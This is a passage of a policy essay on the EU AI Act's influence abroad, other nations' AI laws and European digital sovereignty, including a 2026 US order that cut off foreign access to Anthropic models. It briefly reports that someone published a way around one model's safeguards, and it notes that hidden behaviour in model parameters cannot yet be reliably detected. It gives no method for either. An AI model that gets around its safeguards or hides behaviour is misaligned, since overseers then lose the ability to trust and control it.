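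The cases are limited evidence. None involved the AI Act, and most of the products did arrive, so companies found the European market worth some trouble. They also have a reason to blame regulation for delays with other causes, since the complaint helps them lobby against the rules. But Engler was right on the narrower point that AI products can be split by region.

### A safety document that applies everywhere

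The best evidence for the effect comes from the models that these products run on. The Code requires providers of the most capable models to document how they assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to this requirement and to California's law on frontier models, and the framework does not limit its procedures to models or users in Europe.

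Since California requires much of the same content, most of the document would probably exist without the EU. The part on harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run influence campaigns or interfere in elections, is harder to explain that way. Kodama and Chen's comparison shows that both sets of rules cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only the Code covers harmful manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its own safety policy tracks, but its framework for regulators now covers manipulation. Anthropic's compliance framework, published in December 2025, also covers harmful manipulation, for its frontier models in general.

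This is evidence for the Brussels effect because a company has extended a European requirement to models that people use everywhere. But the practical change may be small. OpenAI's framework sets out three levels of danger for each of the other risks. It sets out none for manipulation and describes the company's approach to that risk as exploratory.

Companies have also influenced Europe's rules, which partly turned what leading companies were already doing into an obligation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recounts that companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, almost two years before the Code. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it said the requirements built on its own earlier policy.

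Testing could become a stronger example of European rules affecting users elsewhere. The Code calls for independent outside evaluators to examine a new frontier model, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and recommends at least 20 working days of access before release. A company cannot test only the European part of a model, so if testing for the AI Office uncovers a danger and the company retrains the model, users in Brazil and Texas benefit too.

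Siegmann and Anderljung were therefore right to think that the effect might extend to the models behind chatbots, which the Commission's 2021 draft did not treat as high-risk. Engler did not discuss these models separately, but he predicted that notices telling people they are talking to a machine would spread, because adding one is trivial. The duty to provide these notices has applied only since August 2026, so there has been little time to test his prediction. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Google signed, but Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presents this as a continuation of the company's existing work on watermarks.

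### Have other countries copied the AI Act?

A law may resemble the AI Act without having been influenced by it. Japan published principles for "human-centric" AI in March 2019, a month before the EU's expert group published the guidelines that made the phrase familiar in Europe. Better evidence of influence would be a drafter who cites the European text, or a provision so specific that two legislatures are unlikely to have written it independently.

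**South Korea's** AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, looks a lot like the European law. It puts duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, requires labels on AI-generated content and makes large foreign providers appoint a local representative. But it bans no uses of AI, its highest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. European influence is plausible but mostly inferred. Korean legislators were discussing AI bills in 2020, before the Commission published its draft. The law's threshold for extra safety duties is 10^26 operations, the same as in President Biden's 2023 order on AI and California's law, while the EU uses 10^25.

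Brazil provides clearer evidence of European influence. The jurists who prepared its main AI bill studied foreign legislation and drew openly on the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 bans some systems that it considers an excessive risk, sets obligations for high-risk ones and allows fines of up to 2% of turnover. It leaves out much of the EU's product-safety system and relies more on impact assessments and on rights for the people affected, such as the right to contest a decision. Unlike the AI Act, it also requires developers to pay for copyrighted training material. The lower house had not voted on the bill by the end of 2025.

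**Vietnam** passed an AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. It sorts systems by risk and requires some high-risk ones to undergo a conformity assessment, the European term for checking a product against legal requirements before sale. Vietnam is a one-party state and has not adopted the independent courts and regulators that are supposed to enforce rights in Europe. The similarities suggest European influence, but Vietnam could have taken several of them from South Korea.

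**Japan** took a different approach, and its AI law shows little European influence. The law, in force since September 2025, promotes AI research and use, and relies on guidance instead of fines. Kamath and Teevan, in *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, quote the Japanese government's aim of avoiding "excessive regulation".

**Canada** came close to following the EU's AI Act. Its government introduced a bill on "high-impact" AI in 2022 and proposed amendments in 2023, including duties for general-purpose systems, partly to align the bill with the Act. The bill died when Parliament was suspended in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister that May, said he would not simply reintroduce it and wanted to put less emphasis on regulation.

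**The United Kingdom** chose a different model after leaving the EU. The government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to challenge a decision. It proposed no new AI law or regulator. Ministers argued that this approach would be easier to adapt than a statute. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, which would have been closer to the EU's chapter on general-purpose models. It repeatedly delayed the bill and had not published one by the end of 2025.

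The documentary evidence of European influence is strongest for Brazil and Canada, but neither had enacted its AI bill by the end of 2025. South Korea and Vietnam passed binding AI laws, but Europe's influence on them is harder to establish. European influence on AI laws has been much weaker than that of the GDPR, which countries from Brazil to Mauritius used as a model.

One explanation is that the AI Act is hard to copy. It combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a single statute, which the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, cited in CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, calls a "patchwork effect". Another difference from the GDPR years, according to Mok, is that many governments now want their own AI industries and worry that strict rules would hold them back.

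European law may also influence other countries less directly. In AI, Law, and Otter Things' *Mid-Spring Self-Promotion* (2026), the legal scholar Marco Almada cites research showing that lawmakers elsewhere have sometimes used European law as proof that regulation is possible. They argue that if companies can comply with detailed rules in Europe, the same companies can comply elsewhere. Almada thinks the Digital Omnibus on AI damaged this argument most. Opponents of regulation can now reply that Europe tried strict rules and regretted it. That reply is unfair to the AI Act, because its high-risk rules had not yet applied to anyone, but it is likely to be effective in a parliamentary debate.

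### The Council of Europe's treaty

Europe can also spread its principles through treaties. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan took part in the negotiations.

The convention requires states to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights and does not undermine democratic institutions. They must provide for oversight and transparency, assess the risks of AI systems, give people a remedy when a system violates their rights, and consider whether to ban some uses. Each state decides how to do this. The convention contains no list of high-risk systems and no fines.

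The convention is looser still on companies. Its duties cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state can either apply the same duties or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". This choice was a compromise after the United States pushed for a narrower treaty. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence.

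The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, and Switzerland in March. Signing does not bind a state to the treaty. It enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and none had done so by mid-2025.

Canada signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty a month after its own AI bill died, and Japan signed while preparing a law without fines. Countries that do not want a law like the AI Act can evidently accept the treaty, probably because it requires much less of them. It spreads the European idea that AI must respect human rights, but it includes few of the EU's rules.

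### Writing the rules together

Kamath and Teevan conclude that the EU should stop expecting others to adopt its rules and instead develop open standards and technical protocols jointly with partners such as India, Brazil and Japan. Governments like these are more likely to keep rules that they helped to write. Kamath and Teevan think Europe could learn from India, whose data protection law relies more heavily on consent than the GDPR does and which has designed a technical system for people to give and withdraw that consent. Brazil considered a competition bill modelled on the Digital Markets Act, then dropped it and drafted changes to its own competition law, drawing on Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

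The obvious objection is that sharing decisions with Japan gives up the original claim of the Brussels effect, that the EU could set the terms alone because of the size of its market. If Japan has an equal say, the rules will probably be lighter than the AI Act, and Europe will have to compromise as other countries do.

The objection is correct, but Europe would give up less than it suggests. Engler pointed out in 2022 that European standards bodies already work closely with international ones, which gives foreign companies and governments a say in the technical rules. On the evidence so far, the power to set AI rules unilaterally has given Europe some influence over how a few American companies assess their models, and very little over other countries' laws.

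## Can Europe govern AI that is mostly built elsewhere?

Many countries regulate medicines they could not make themselves, and their rules still work. AI may be different, because companies usually run the most capable models on their own servers and can cut off users in another country within hours. Critics of the third way say depending on such models would make Europe a rule-taker, forced to accept terms set abroad no matter how good its own laws were.

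### What digital sovereignty means

Digital sovereignty is the freedom to choose technology without anyone being able to cut off access to it. Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad stress in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) that this does not mean isolation. A country that can easily switch between several foreign suppliers has this freedom even if it makes none of the technology itself.

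Self-sufficiency is a much harder goal, and not even the United States has reached it. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) notes that Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make nearly all of its chips, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

The EU can fine an American company because the company wants to sell to Europeans, but this regulatory power does not give Europe a model to use if the company leaves. *Programmable Sovereignty* describes the same split in academic research. Some scholars look for sovereignty in factories, models and compute, while others, including Bradford, look for it in law, standards and market access. According to Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, the Commission's July 2026 cybersecurity plan concedes that frontier capabilities come mainly from outside the EU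 and that opaque decisions often determine who gets them.

### The rule-taker argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI becomes essential to the economy, public services and defence.
2. Europe's access to it depends on models and compute that foreign companies control.
3. Those companies or their governments can withdraw that access.
4. Europe therefore has to accept their terms, including on how it regulates them.

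The most discussed recent version is Europe 2031, a five-year scenario that Daan Juijn, research director of the Arq Foundation think tank, and seven co-authors published on 11 June 2026. In its *Summary* (2026), the US government starts rationing frontier AI by country in 2029 and halves the compute that most of Europe can get from American cloud companies. By 2031, Europe can choose only between American protection, dependence on China and isolation.

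Whether Europe needs the most advanced AI is the least certain part. Juijn and his co-authors expect AI to match or exceed the industrial revolution within years. The technology policy researcher Frederike Kaltheuner objects that they hide this and several other assumptions inside a gripping story: that AI will spread through the economy with little friction, that the leading companies will keep their lead, that the countries using the best models will keep enough of the gains, and that Washington and Beijing will ban open-weight models. She adds that the scenario describes in vivid detail what Europe would lose by ignoring these assumptions, but not what it would lose by acting on them if they are wrong.

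Her objection weakens the scenario more than the argument. A cut-off could hurt Europe even without an industrial revolution if important services used the models and could not replace them quickly. The harm would depend largely on how good the substitutes are. Kaltheuner cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that other models now trail the frontier by three to four months on average, compared with as much as one to two years in 2023–24. But Barczentewicz wrote in May, in *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (2026), that the gap was widening. The more than 100 experts who advised the AI Office considered non-frontier models an imperfect substitute (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, 2026).

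For most office work, a model that is a few months behind would probably be good enough. In cybersecurity it might not be, because defenders need to find the flaws in their systems before attackers with a better model do.

### How much Europe depends on others

There is less doubt about the dependence itself. The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI compute, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Other figures point the same way:

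| Measure | Figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute | Europe about 5%, United States about 80% | Europe 2031, June 2026 |
| Power capacity of Europe's AI compute | About 2 gigawatts | Kaltheuner, 2026 |
| Technology that the EU gets from non-EU countries | More than 80% | EU figures in Nolan, June 2026 |
| Cloud computing that the EU gets from non-EU countries | 70% | EU figures in Nolan, June 2026 |
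| Research spending by software companies in 2023 | American companies €181 billion, about ten times as much as EU companies | Brookings, September 2025 |

The investment gap is growing. The Commission says Europe needs €200 billion for data centres by 2036, mostly from private investors. Juijn told Science|Business that the large American cloud companies were spending that much every quarter (*Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, 2026).

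Paris-based Mistral is the EU's most credible developer of advanced models, but Nolan reports that its models lag behind American ones. In June, Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's May valuation at $965 billion, about forty times as much.

Importing a large share of its technology does not necessarily prevent Europe from switching suppliers. Germany, France and the Netherlands have already replaced Microsoft products in some of their public-sector systems. But a government that wants to replace a frontier AI model has few alternatives from outside the United States and China.

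### What the June 2026 cut-off proved

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model at the time. The next day, someone published what they said was a way around its safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, both inside the United States and abroad, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity system on which Fable 5 is built. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips.

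Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). A few government-approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 about a week earlier, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026). Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according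 to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

This shows that the American government can withdraw frontier AI from Europe within a day and without asking its allies. The OpenAI request suggests that Europe could also lose access without a switch-off, if Washington decides who gets each new model first.

But the episode is weak evidence that Europe must accept American terms. Washington gave security as its reason, and the conditions for lifting the order applied to Anthropic, not to the EU. The British politician Al Carns said hospitals and companies had lost access to Fable 5, but it had been available for only three days, so they can hardly have come to depend on it. The cut-off also evidently did not deter the AI Office, which began questioning American developers eight weeks after the controls ended.

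The order also hurt the United States, since American customers lost the models too. The prospect of similar harm might not protect Europe next time, because Washington could cut off only foreigners if AI companies start checking their users' nationality in advance.

Juijn thinks Europe could lose its influence over AI companies even without an order from Washington. He expects compute to become so scarce that American companies will have little reason to keep their European customers. This seems too strong, because a company short of compute would still sell to whoever paid the most, and Europeans can pay. Most of the AI Act's duties on frontier models also concern the model as a whole, so serving one more European customer adds little to the cost of complying. His argument is much stronger if a government allocates the compute, because then Europe could not outbid other customers.

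### Building European compute

The Commission's main answer on compute is InvestAI, an investment programme it announced in February 2025. Part of the money is for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI models. An informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the Commission's *AI Gigafactories*.

The EU's formal tender for AI gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026. It allows for up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 advanced processors each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

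The headline figure is €30 billion, but very little of that is certain:

- The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, and participating states must at least match it.
- A further €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028. States would have to match that too, which would bring public money to about €10 billion.
- The remaining €20 billion or more has to come from private investors.

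Companies have to finance the construction of the EU's AI gigafactories without public money. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, and the EU's share cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment.

By early December the EU had not chosen a single site. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that no bids had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so this is weak evidence that they lack interest. More worrying, on 5 November the organisers moved the deadline for the four smaller sites to February 2027 because some governments had not yet committed their money. At least one serious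 group plans to bid. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia and three other companies want to build a gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Sites have up to 18 months after the contracts are signed to start operating, so Europe will probably not have a working gigafactory before the second half of 2028.

It is also unclear who will use them. The tender lets hyperscalers be anchor customers, the large early customers that make a project profitable. Open Future points out that the services they run there may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. A project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on Amazon and Microsoft could therefore end up renting space to those companies. Renting to hyperscalers may be the only way to fill the buildings at first, but bidders must present a plan for finding other customers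 over time.

Electricity is expensive in Europe, and the chips will be mostly American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure them, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. But depending on American chips is less dangerous than depending on American models. Chips keep working after delivery, so an export ban would stop Europe from expanding or replacing its equipment but would not immediately shut down existing sites.

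### Buying European

EuroStack, a campaign for European-owned technology at every level from chips to software, puts more weight on demand. European cloud companies lack the customers to justify buying expensive AI hardware, and customers go to the hyperscalers because the hyperscalers already have it. Public bodies could break this cycle by committing to buy European technology. The campaign wants €300 billion of investment over ten years.

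Brookings considers this roughly the right order of magnitude but doubts that it is enough, since five American companies planned to spend up to $320 billion on AI in 2025 alone. Gaia-X, an earlier European cloud project, achieved little. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, argues that Europe cannot reach the frontier through procurement, and that EU rules should judge suppliers by whether their governments are likely to use them against Europe, not by whether they are foreign. After June, that test would not obviously favour American suppliers.

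The Commission took up part of the EuroStack programme in its Technological Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026. It proposed a new Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act, along with strategies on open-source software and energy. The Commission hopes to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

The package targets €422 billion of investment over about a decade. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) breaks this down into €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories, and €2 billion for open source. The Commission hopes to attract most of this money, largely from private investors, and has not settled how to finance it.

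The procurement rule is weaker than EuroStack wanted. The Cloud and AI Development Act would create four levels of sovereignty, with stricter demands for more sensitive public uses. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European requirement, and any supplier could compete for the rest. Member states would decide how to enforce the rule. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who heads the EuroStack Industry Initiative, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had watered it down under American pressure.

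Whether 10% is too little depends on the purpose. If those contracts cover the hospitals, power grids and emergency services that could not operate through a cut-off, the rule could protect them fairly well, but it would not give European cloud companies enough business to catch up with the hyperscalers.

### Hosting American compute in exchange for access

Juijn and his co-authors think Europe has already lost the race to build frontier language models, though they would still fund some research into alternatives. They want American companies to help build tens of gigawatts of compute in Europe, under European jurisdiction, and to guarantee access to frontier AI in return. Juijn says European ownership would be better but is no longer realistic in the time available. Having so much American equipment on its territory would also give Europe bargaining power.

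Kaltheuner calculates that the goal of hosting 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031 means expanding capacity from about 2 gigawatts to 55. Running that capacity continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024.

She also doubts the guarantee, because in the scenario Washington halves Europe's compute as a routine response to scarcity. That is slightly unfair, since the scenario describes a Europe that ignored its authors' advice and built no leverage. But the American order of June 2026 is better support for her point. It depended on the user's nationality, so it would have applied equally to a European using Fable 5 on a server in Frankfurt, and Anthropic could not have promised otherwise. Only Washington could give a meaningful guarantee, and it would have to keep its word in the kind of emergency that led to the June order.

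Caffarra (2026) argues in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that Europe would lose bargaining power after the deal, because gains go to whoever has the better alternatives. Once a factory has built its processes around one American model and given it access to designs, prices and customer contracts, it can't easily switch to another supplier, and the current one can change the terms. She doesn't expect any contract to prevent this for long. European companies built businesses on American app stores and search engines because they expected fair terms, which she says they did not get.

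This is the strongest objection to the hosting strategy, though Caffarra's organisation campaigns for the alternative. But she does not show that hosting American compute would stop Europe from staying free to use other suppliers. Governments could require companies to make it easy to switch models, and a data centre on European soil could run models from several suppliers. The danger comes mainly from exclusive deals, which American companies have a strong incentive to seek.

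### Keeping alternatives open

A more modest strategy is selective sovereignty, which means removing only the most dangerous dependencies and accepting the rest. Bradford argues for it in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026) as a middle path between the illusion of total sovereignty and resignation to being a vassal. Blockmans also supports it in *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda* (2026), but warns that using Europe's trade and regulatory powers more aggressively could raise costs for European companies and provoke retaliation.

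Open-weight models are the cheapest part of this strategy. A hospital running a downloaded model on its own computers would have been unaffected by the events of 12 June. European developers can also adapt such a model for far less than it costs to train a frontier model from scratch. The Oxford law professor Sandra Wachter favours smaller, more efficient models for a similar reason, and doubts that a lead of a few percentage points justifies an all-out race.

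But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Kaltheuner's own example of a model close to the American frontier is GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Beijing cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, but it could stop Chinese companies from releasing the next one. Chinese developers also decide what their models learn about politically sensitive subjects, and nobody can yet reliably check a model's parameters for hidden behaviour. Building public services on Chinese AI would also be awkward for a bloc that defines itself against China's state-driven approach. The French company Mistral also releases open-weight models, which is a good reason to support it even if it never reaches the frontier.

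Europe's best source of leverage is ASML, since nobody can make the most advanced AI chips without its machines. But Europe would find this leverage hard to use. ASML makes the light sources for these machines in California, so Washington has leverage over the company too. Refusing to sell new machines would also take months or years to affect the supply of chips, whereas Washington cut off Fable 5 in a day. And a ban would hurt TSMC and the allies that depend on it. ASML is therefore more useful for discouraging a long American embargo than for ending a short one.

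Alliances could make up for some of this. Brookings suggests a shared set of AI technologies with countries such as Japan, South Korea, Canada, India and the United Kingdom, but admits that no one has explained why these countries should choose Europe over a partner with more advanced AI. Europe 2031 also calls for a coalition of middle powers, but Kaltheuner notes that its members would compete with one another for the same chips and investment.

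Selective sovereignty still looks like the best of the three strategies, because it makes sense even if forecasts of rapid AI progress are wrong. It would also let Europe host some American data centres. Its main weakness is that it relies on open-weight models staying close to the frontier. If those models fell several years behind, or if China and the United States both stopped releasing them, Europe would need the guaranteed access that Juijn and his co-authors want, and would have to negotiate for it from a much weaker position.
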